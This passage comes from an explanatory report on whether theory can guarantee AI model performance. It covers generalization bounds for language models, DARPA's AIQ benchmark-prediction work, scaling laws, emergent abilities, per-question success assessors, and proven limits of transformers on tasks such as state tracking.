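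Dziugaite and Roy (2017) searched directly for the spread that gave the lowest bound, and obtained a non-vacuous one for a neural network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained bounds for networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs by compressing the networks, but describes these bounds as "far from tight". It estimates that a sharp bound for a network with 10 percent training error and 30 percent test error would require compressing it to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size the paper achieved. The formula above would then give a limit of about 37 percent. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), work from 2022 obtained a limit of 40.9 percent for an ImageNet network called MobileViT. That is far better than guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories, but too high to justify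 approving a safety system.

### Bounds for language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is 1 bit if it gave the actual next token a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Giving them all equal probability gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

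Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to have a maximum, but this loss has none because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing some random guessing into every prediction. They also treated whole documents as the independent examples, because tokens in a text depend on one another. This left them with so few examples that they had to compress the model drastically. They trained only a small set of numbers, from which a computer could rebuild all 124 million parameters of a small GPT-2.

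The proven upper bound on this compressed model's loss was 12.12 bits, and its measured loss was 10.53. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text. With ordinary training, the same design had a measured loss of 4.35 bits and a bound of 70.76. The ordinary model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, with no useful guarantee. The compressed model typically gives it about 1 in 1,500, and its bound guarantees a typical probability of at least 1 in 4,450.

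Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then counted tokens instead of documents as examples in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. These differences average zero whatever came earlier, so a relative of Hoeffding's inequality still applies. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they had enough examples to prove bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models with no compression beyond rounding the parameters to about 2 bits each. For the model with 7 billion parameters, they proved that the loss is at most 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for random guessing, and that the model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 47.6 percent of the time.

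The limits are worse for the version with 70 billion parameters, at 6.14 bits and 56.2 percent, although larger models in the family have a lower measured loss. A buyer who ranked the two by their guarantees would therefore choose the weaker model. The difference comes from the penalty, which at 2 bits per parameter adds about 6 percentage points to the limit on the smaller model's error rate and about 20 to the larger model's.

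Counting tokens also weakens the claim, because the expected value is taken over the next token with the preceding text fixed. If a training document contains "the convoy crossed the", the bound covers the possibility that the next word could have been "bridge" instead of "river", but not a new report about another convoy. In response, the paper reports that an estimate of the bounded quantity has a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But that figure comes from four GPT-2 models of increasing size, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly across them.

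Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by using the fact that a good model's loss varies less from token to token. They tested it on the Pythia family of open models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but had to leave out the largest because it did not compress properly. In a typical case, with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the training loss is about 2.9 bits and the true loss is at most 2.6 bits higher. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 13 percent in training is thus guaranteed a typical probability of at least about 2 percent.

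Finzi and colleagues also offer an explanation of why larger models generalize well. The information a model has absorbed from its data is at most the sum, over all batches of training text, of its loss when the batch first appeared minus its final loss, measured in bits. In the Pythia models, this sum grew roughly with the square root of model size, while the training data grew in proportion to model size. The information per token therefore falls as models grow, and so does the penalty. This explanation assumes that loss keeps falling with scale in the familiar pattern, which they do not explain.

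Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal base the penalty on how many features the model uses overall, without compressing its parameters. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a fixed dictionary. GPT-2 used 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so the dictionary hardly restricts the model.

| Model | Measured loss | Proved limit | Random guessing |
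|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary training (Lotfi and colleagues) | 4.35 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, compressed (Lotfi and colleagues) | 10.53 | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Typical case, in round numbers (Finzi and colleagues) | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, by features (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, by features (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

All figures are in bits per token, but the papers measure loss on different texts and with different amounts of smoothing, so only figures in the same row can safely be compared. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss on their 70,000 test sequences would give a tighter bound. That bound would be within 0.1 bits of the measured loss, while theirs is more than 7 bits above it. They defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalizes.

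### From next tokens to tasks

A buyer cares more about whether answers are right than about bits per token. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the share of tasks that a model gets right. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and database queries.

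Their penalty covers only the changes to the model, since the original existed before this training began. They first trained a "teacher" version without restrictions. They then trained a "student" version to imitate the teacher by adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five values. On average, the student's changes took up 14,796 times less space than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the performance of standard fine-tuning. In four fields, with between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training tasks each, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy also exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 percent, so the student can't have improved only by memorising answers.

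This is much closer to being usable in a guardrail. An organisation might let the model write database queries unattended only if its guaranteed accuracy exceeds some threshold. It would first have to check that the original model had not already seen the training tasks, since the prior must not depend on them and many such problems are public. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the bound fails if the tasks in use differ from those in training, and that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for models a hundred times larger.

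An even smaller change is to choose only the model's prompt, the instructions it receives. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits to specify. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is still 74 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* therefore recommends more informative priors. If the prior gave each token of a sensible prompt a probability of 1 in 20 on average, the penalty would drop to about 39 points.

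### What a guardrail needs to know

The bounds on next-token loss are averages over all tokens, but harm may depend on a single token. "Do not fire" and "do now fire" differ by one word. Suppose that on one token in a thousand, a model gives the right token a millionth of the probability it should. Each failure adds about 20 bits to the loss on that token, but together the failures raise the average loss by only 0.02 bits. The gap between measured and guaranteed loss in Finzi and colleagues' typical case is more than a hundred times as large, so the bound could not reveal the problem.

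Next-token loss also measures how well a model continues text that people wrote, whereas a model in use continues its own text, including any earlier mistakes. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of generated text may be more relevant. In the LLaMA2 results, for example, the versions Meta tuned for conversation have worse bounds than the untuned versions (4.54 bits against 4.28 for the smallest model), even though most people use the models for conversation.

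These bounds also cannot establish the low failure rates that critical systems require. Even if a network were compressed to 100,000 bits and made no errors on its training data, bounding its error rate at one in a billion would take about 69 trillion independent labelled examples. Testing one fixed model to that standard takes three billion, which is already impractical.

For more modest targets, fresh test cases usually work better than training data. An ordinary test on 4,096 new tasks, the number Zhu and colleagues used to estimate their model's accuracy, would come within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy and would not require compressing the model. The penalty in bounds from training data is largest where labelled cases are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease, which is also where such bounds seem most attractive. With 2,000 scans, a penalty of 5 points limits the model's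 description to 10 bits.

The oldest and simplest of these bounds is useful for choosing among finished models, because ten bits are still enough to identify one of about 1,000. Developers often try many models, prompts or alarm thresholds on the same test cases and report the best score. If the procurement office tries its 1,000 classifiers on 2,000 test images, it can add 5 percentage points to the winner's error rate to get a valid upper limit on its true error rate, provided it fixed the list of candidates before looking at the results.

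## Can theory predict where a general-purpose model will succeed?

Zhu and colleagues could bound a model's accuracy only on the kinds of task they had trained it for. Organisations want to use general-purpose models on tasks that nobody trained or tested them for, and a high score on one task is a poor guide to the next. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what a model can do, and when and why. The program's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, explains that measurement alone isn't enough because evaluators now quiz models as they would a person, and there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answer when somebody rewords the question, let alone in real use.

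### What AIQ set out to show

The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels:

- **Specific problems.** From a model's results on some test questions, researchers predict its results on similar questions that they held back.
- **Classes of problems.** Researchers predict how well a model handles a whole capability, such as logical reasoning, and how capabilities combine. For example, a model that can read maps and do arithmetic may or may not be able to plan a convoy's fuel stops.
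- **Natural classes.** Researchers start from a class of problems and work out which kind of model suits it, ideally before anyone trains one. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, open models from Meta and Microsoft, would be better at logical reasoning.

Theory teams derive the mathematical results and write software that turns them into predictions. Evaluation teams then check the predictions on full-size models. No organisation may do both, which keeps the checks independent. The program has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture.

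For specific problems, predictions "should be within 5% of the test value". The passage gives no probability for meeting this target, so it is unclear how many predictions may miss it. It also doesn't specify whether 5% means percentage points or a share of the score. If a model scores 20%, the permitted range would be 15% to 25% using percentage points, or 19% to 21% using a share of the score.

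Testing a model on a random sample of about 400 questions from a large benchmark (a standard set of test questions) estimates its score on the full benchmark to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, and requires no theory of the model. A theory is therefore useful only if it needs far fewer questions or predicts scores on questions of a different kind.

### A theorem about models that answer alike

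One funded team has published results that can be compared with this target. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) predict a new model's benchmark score from its answers to a few questions and stored answers from models whose scores are already known. The method has four steps.

1. Collect every model's answers to the same small set of questions.
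2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the numbers simply record which option the model chose.
3. Measure how far apart the answers of each pair of models are, and place every model as a point in an eight-dimensional space that reproduces these distances as closely as possible.
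4. Predict the new model's score from the scores of the models around it.

The theorem covers the simplest version of the last step, which copies the score of the nearest model. With enough reference models and enough repeated answers from each, the mean squared error of this prediction falls below any chosen level with high probability. The prediction therefore eventually becomes more accurate than simply using the new model's score on the small set of questions, because that estimate doesn't improve with more reference models.

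The proof assumes that the scores of two models never differ by more than some number γ times the distance between their points (Lipschitz continuity). It also assumes that the population of models has no gaps, so that with enough reference models, one will lie within a small distance ε of the new model. If the estimated position of each point is wrong by at most c, the scores of the new model and its nearest reference model differ by less than γ(4c + ε). Repeated answers shrink c, and more reference models shrink ε.

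The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about γ, which is doubtful for small sets of questions. Suppose the set is a single multiple-choice question and each model gives the same answer every time it is asked. All the models that choose B then occupy the same point, so the assumption requires them to have the same score on the whole exam. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that with only part of a benchmark the assumption holds "in a probabilistic sense". The theorem also gives no value for γ or for the number of models needed, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular model.

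The paper also points out that a prediction copied from a neighbour can never exceed the best score among the reference models, so it will be too low for a new model that outperforms them all. Operators have the least experience with such models.

The experiments used up to 95 models and four tasks from HELM-Lite, a public suite of language-model tests. When predicting a model's score, the team hid all other models from the same family to make the test harder. They fitted a straight line relating position to score, which worked better than copying the nearest score but is not the method in the theorem. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

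| Task (questions in the full test) | Guess the average of the other models | Score on 16 questions | Prediction from 16 answers | Score on 64 questions | Prediction from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning (2,047) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medical exam (1,000) | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translation (678) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics (437) | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

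On legal reasoning, 16 answers gave almost as good an estimate as an ordinary test of 64 questions. On mathematics, the method was slightly worse than the ordinary test with 16 questions and much worse with 64. An average error of 5 points can mean little. In the translation row, guessing the average of the other models' scores achieves it without asking the new model any questions, because the models' scores hardly differ.

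### Predictions for tests a model has not taken

The method requires all models to have answered the same questions, which is rare outside curated leaderboards. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also funded by AIQ, reports that a large public store of results covers only 15 percent of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Its new method compares answers to similar questions as well as identical ones, and gives more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are more alike.

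The models' estimated positions provably converge on the true ones even if no two models have answered the same question. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many questions. The bound also depends on properties of the whole population of models, and nobody knows these in advance. Another theorem shows that with enough reference models whose scores are known exactly, the new method's mean squared error is no larger than the old method's, though both methods' estimates could still be far from the truth.

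Helm and colleagues tested 93 models on 18 tasks and 45 models on another 16. When they combined their prediction with a model's score on eight questions per task, the average error was 7.3 points in one collection and 5.0 in the other, compared with 9.2 and 8.1 for the score alone.

The researchers also predicted scores on tasks where the new model had answered no questions, which is closer to an operator's problem. The average errors were 10.4 and 7.0 points when about half of the pairings of model and task had results. The method needs other models' results on the task, so it can't be used for a task that no model has attempted. The researchers removed results at random, but in practice which results are missing depends partly on who developed a model and how well they expect it to do.

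Other teams have published fewer results that can be checked against the target. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award of about $1.8 million to the research institute SRI International. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award to Make AI* announces a DARPA project of similar size that aims to build "a certifiable safety net" for language models, but it doesn't name AIQ. The project's members include Andrew Wilson of New York University, who worked on several of the language-model bounds in the previous section.

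*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026), a related paper that Priebe co-wrote, proposes the same geometry as a foundation for guarantees about machine translations from English to Zulu. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly picked four English sentences, marked out the region between them in the space of embeddings, and found the ten new sentences closest to its centre. On average, the machine translations of 5.47 of the ten fell inside the region between the human translations of the original four. The geometry of the English sentences therefore partly carried over to the Zulu ones, but this measurement is not yet a guarantee.

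### MAGNET and the first year of the program

Kitware, an American software company, has a $3.7 million contract to check the theory teams' claims, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Its tool is MAGNET, the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit. Theorists write a claim and its assumptions on a structured "evaluation card", and the software runs experiments that could refute the claim. *MAGNET*, a paper from early in the program, describes the toolkit as a prototype.

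Suppose a card includes the claim that 95 percent of predictions for some class of models will be within 5 points of the actual result. If only 80 of 100 predictions are that close, either the proof is wrong or, more probably, one of its assumptions is false for these models. If 96 are, the results are consistent with the claim, but only for the models and tasks tested. Checking predictions this way is useful because assumptions such as a limit on γ are hard to verify directly.

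In July 2026, people from the program helped organise a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 accepted papers. According to ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), the organisers aimed to move from measuring capabilities afterwards to "ex ante guarantees", made before anyone uses the model. They planned a white paper, a checklist for designing benchmarks and a set of challenge problems.

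Patrick Shafto, who manages AIQ at DARPA, gave a keynote on the program's progress after one year. The abstract of his talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, states that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", and mentions promising avenues without giving results. According to Kitware, he also described using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a limit on prediction error follows from the assumption about γ, but not that the assumption is true of Llama.

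No program-wide results appear to be public. Neither Kitware's accounts nor the abstract of Shafto's talk includes the number of theorems tested or the share of predictions that came within 5 percent. The schedule may explain why, since DARPA planned a formal evaluation at the end of each phase, and an 18-month phase counted from SRI's award in May 2025 would end in November 2026.

### Forecasts from past scores and from scale

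So far, methods that aren't based on a theorem do about as well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), by Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, introduces BenchPress, which predicts the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks. It assigns two numbers to each model and two to each benchmark, chosen so that multiplying the model's numbers by the benchmark's and adding the results reproduces the known scores (on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent). The same calculation then gives the missing scores. The median error was 4.6 points.

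Helm and colleagues compared their method with this kind of calculation on tasks the new model had not attempted. With all reference models available, their method had an error of 10.4 points against 10.5 in one collection and 7.0 against 9.6 in the other. Its advantage in the first collection was clearer with only ten reference models. The stored answers therefore add some information beyond the scores, but the amount varies a good deal.

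Developers also need forecasts for models that don't exist yet. They use scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L is in units of about 1.44 bits. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.94, or about 2.8 bits per token. Doubling the parameters alone would lower this by only about 0.03 bits. The exponents come from fitting the data and not from a proof, and Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants fitted the original experiments poorly.

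Such curves can still predict far beyond the models used to fit them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI's forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve problems in a programming test were mostly close, but the model did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, results had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

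### The dispute over sudden abilities

Loss can fall smoothly without useful ability rising smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. It calls an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted it. This would mean that an operator can't predict what the next model can do by testing the current one.

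Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If mistakes are independent, the expected score is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
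|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in predicting single tokens looks like a sudden leap when only perfect answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the GPT-3 models they tested improved smoothly. The AIQ solicitation adopts this view, calling apparently unpredictable abilities "a consequence of uninformed evaluation based on improper scoring metrics".

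I think that goes too far. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A strict score is also often the right one. A map reference with one wrong digit points to a different place, so someone who uses a model to pass on coordinates needs to know how often the whole reference is right.

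The calculation can be used to forecast some jumps, by predicting the per-token accuracy p and then computing p^10, but it also magnifies errors. If the forecast for p is 95 percent and the true value is 90 percent, the predicted rate of perfect answers is about 60 percent, while the true rate is about 35 percent.

### Predicting success on a single question

An operator can't tell from a forecast of a model's average score which requests the model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success question by question. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning or knowledge of a subject. They then had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the highest.

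The researchers plotted each of 15 models' success rate against the demand on each scale. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model might have an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2.5 in some field of knowledge, which would explain why it solves a hard puzzle but fails an easier-looking question about chemistry. A separate program learned to predict from the 18 ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. It did better than predictors that used embeddings of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data.

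Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported that these predictions were right about 88 percent of the time for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive this is depends on the model's own success rate, since always predicting success for a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly would be right 80 percent of the time. The ratings also come from a language model, so a question that looks easy but contains a trap may get a low rating and a confident, wrong forecast.

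PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), measures how useful such forecasts are. It pairs a language model with an assessor, a program that predicts from the question whether the model will succeed. The operator sets a maximum error rate, and the pair's score is the share of questions it can accept without exceeding that rate.

On this measure, a less accurate model can be the better choice. Suppose the operator tolerates errors on 5 percent of accepted questions. Model A answers 70 percent of all questions correctly, and its assessor recognises exactly which ones, so the operator can use it for at least 70 percent of questions. Model B answers 90 percent correctly, but no assessor can predict its failures. Whichever questions the assessor accepts, about 10 percent of the answers will be wrong, so the operator can't use Model B at all.

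### What a prediction within 5 percent would permit

A method whose predictions are off by 5 points on average can be far off for a particular model. Up to a quarter of its predictions could be off by 20 points or more under Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its mean. A model predicted to score 95 percent might score only 75 percent.

Conformal prediction can turn past prediction errors into a guarantee. If we set aside 93 models that played no part in fitting the prediction method, the margin for a 95 percent guarantee would be the 90th smallest of their prediction errors. If that error were 15 points, a new model would have at least a 95 percent chance of scoring within 15 points of its prediction. But the guarantee requires the new model to be exchangeable with the 93 set aside. Developers build new models to be better than the old ones,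 so this assumption is weakest for the newest models.

Even a prediction guaranteed to be within 5 points of the true score would be too imprecise for many decisions. The commander in our earlier example accepted an error rate of up to 5 percent. With a margin of 5 points, only a predicted score of 100 percent would show that a model meets this limit. At a predicted score of 98 percent, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 7 percent.

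Such a prediction is more useful for deciding what to test. A procurement office with 200 candidate models could drop those with a predicted score of 60 percent and spend its money testing the best ten properly. It could also check cheaply whether an update has made a model much worse, which Helm and colleagues consider a more common need than evaluating the most advanced models. A mistake at this stage wastes time or eliminates a good candidate, but the office would still fully test a model before anyone relied on it.

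An operator could let a model work unattended on some requests by combining an assessor with the tests described earlier. The assessor would send the model only the requests it predicts the model will answer correctly, and send the rest to a person. After fixing the assessor's threshold, the operator would check the model's answers to 300 new requests that met it. If all were right, the operator could be 95 percent confident that the model's error rate on such requests is below 1 percent, however the assessor works, as long as requests keep arising in the same way.

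## Are there tasks that a given kind of model cannot do?

An assessor usually has to learn from past failures where a model is likely to fail again. For some tasks, though, theory can identify failures before anyone runs a test, because they follow from the model's design and affect every model of that design, whatever its training data. An organisation could then rule out a task instead of measuring how badly a model does it. But most of these results concern a model on its own, while many deployed models write out their reasoning, search databases and run programs.

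### A fixed number of rounds

Nearly all general-purpose language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer's computation as a series of parallel stages. The transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds to every list a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each list separately. Each layer handles all positions at the same time. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token.

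A model with 60 layers therefore performs 60 rounds of computation, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt increases the computation done in parallel within each round, but not the number of rounds. A fixed number of rounds is enough for counting how often "tank" appears in a report, because the model can check all the words at once. It is a handicap when each step of a task needs the result of the previous step.

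Computer scientists make this precise by comparing a transformer to a circuit of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

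In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof assumes that the number of bits in each number inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a million-token prompt, 20 bits are enough to identify any position but far too few to encode the whole prompt. The assumption covers real networks, which use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical levels.

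The theorem doesn't by itself show that any useful task is impossible for a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal list several that would be, including solving systems of linear equations and planning, but only if TC0 is strictly smaller than certain classes that contain it. Most complexity theorists believe that it is, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so a transformer may solve such a problem perfectly on every input anyone will give it and fail only on longer ones.

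### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Suppose five people start in rooms 1 to 5, and a log records who swaps rooms with whom. Ann starts in room 1, Ben in 2 and Cem in 3. If Ann and Ben swap, and then Ben and Cem swap, Ann ends up in room 2, Ben in 3 and Cem in 1. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, Ann ends up in room 3, Ben in 1 and Cem in 2. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough to work out who ends up where.

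Tracking swaps among up to four people can be split into a few counting problems, which puts the task in TC0. With five or more people, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), the task is complete for the class NC1, in which the number of layers of gates may grow with the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that a fixed-depth solution for swaps would give a fixed-depth solution for every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most complexity theorists expect, no transformer can track these swaps in one pass for logs of every length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking the pieces in a chess game from a list of moves is just as hard.

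The logarithm comes from merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the five people, and then merging these rearrangements in pairs until one is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging and a million take 20. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of rounds, but that may be enough for a very long sequence. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer model could in principle handle about a million swaps, so the theorem wouldn't explain why such a model failed after 100.

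### Looking up one fact through another

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) shows a limit that applies only to a single attention layer. The limit starts at a definite size, and its proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists which truck carries each of 10,000 crates and which depot each of 10,000 trucks is going to, then asks where crate 23 is going. The answer requires looking up the crate's truck and then that truck's depot, which mathematicians call function composition.

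At the position of the question, the layer has to collect information from the list of depots before it knows which truck carries the crate, so it must collect enough to answer for any truck. Describing where n trucks are going, with n possible depots, takes n × log₂ n bits. A layer with H attention heads (attention steps that run side by side), d numbers per head and p bits per number can collect only H × (d + 1) × p bits from that list. If this is less than n × log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong.

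With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer collects about 66,000 bits, so the limit applies at about 5,300 trucks or more. Ten thousand trucks need about 133,000 bits, and the theorem then gives an average error rate of at least 17 percent over all possible lists and questions.

A second layer removes the problem, because the first layer can find the truck and the second can find the depot. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to any fixed number of layers by using longer chains of look-ups, which are less common in practice than questions that need only two.

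### The price of writing out steps

All these limits on a single pass change when a model can read its own output. In the swap task, it can write down who is in which room after the first swap, read that back, and apply the second swap. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the answer.

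The benefit of writing out intermediate steps depends on how many steps the transformer writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If their number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can track swaps, or anything else with a fixed number of possible states. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

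No fixed limit on the number of steps a transformer writes out lets it solve every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising the limit even slightly, say from n² to n^2.02 steps for an input of length n, always lets transformers solve new problems. They relied on earlier proofs that a transformer can match t steps of an ordinary computer program with about t written steps, and that a program needs roughly t² steps to imitate t steps of a transformer, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. Since programs provably solve more problems when they have more time, transformers must solve more when they have more steps. This argument alone separates only limits that are very far apart, such as t and t⁹. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps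 smaller relative to the length of the input.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Letting the model call a program avoids part of this problem, because a few lines of ordinary code can track a million swaps exactly. The model then only has to convert the log into a form the code can read.

### Where models fail in experiments

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests whether models fail where theory predicts. Its four levels of difficulty differ in how a sequence of updates can change a variable's value. The researchers trained small models (275 million parameters) on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Some were transformers and others were recurrent networks, which carry a stored state forward from each token to the next.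 In theory, one version of these recurrent networks can track swaps through sequences of any length.

| Update | Example | In TC0? | Trained transformers | Trained recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | x is 4 | Yes | Fail on longer sequences | Succeed at all lengths |
| Overwrite | x was 4 and is now 2 | Yes | Fail on longer sequences | Succeed at all lengths |
| Change a value by a set amount | x goes up by 5 | Yes | Fail on longer sequences | Succeed at all lengths |
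| Swap | x and y trade values | Probably not | Fail even at training lengths | Succeed at training lengths, fail on much longer ones |

The swap row broadly fits the theory, which predicts that recurrent networks will do better than transformers. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found the same contrast for swaps written as computer code. But the transformers also failed on longer sequences in the three easier rows. For variables that never change, even the strictest theoretical model of a transformer can succeed at every length, so those failures must come from what the networks learned.

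Models trained on ordinary text did worse than the theory allows. Two open models with 7 billion parameters did no better than chance on swaps at any length, although one of them includes recurrent layers that could track swaps in principle. Models did much worse on the same updates when the prompt described them as changes to spreadsheet cells. Four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easiest levels but fell to chance on the two hardest once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. One of those two hardest levels lies inside TC0, so the TC0 limit can't explain the failures there.

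Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, measured how much written steps help. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave the right result after two rearrangements of five items in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning, and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out steps. Two rearrangements are far too few for the TC0 limit to matter. Without written steps, the model usually just repeated the latest rearrangement, which suggests it had never learned to combine them internally, even though its layers would allow it.

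Lee also gave ten models logs of up to 1,000 room swaps, with five logs at each length. Three models solved all five of the longest logs by reasoning alone. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, typically used 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at each length, in line with the theory's prediction that the number of steps grows in proportion to the log's length. Another model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every 1,000-swap log without giving an answer. Three others located fewer people correctly, on average, than they would have by answering that nobody had moved.

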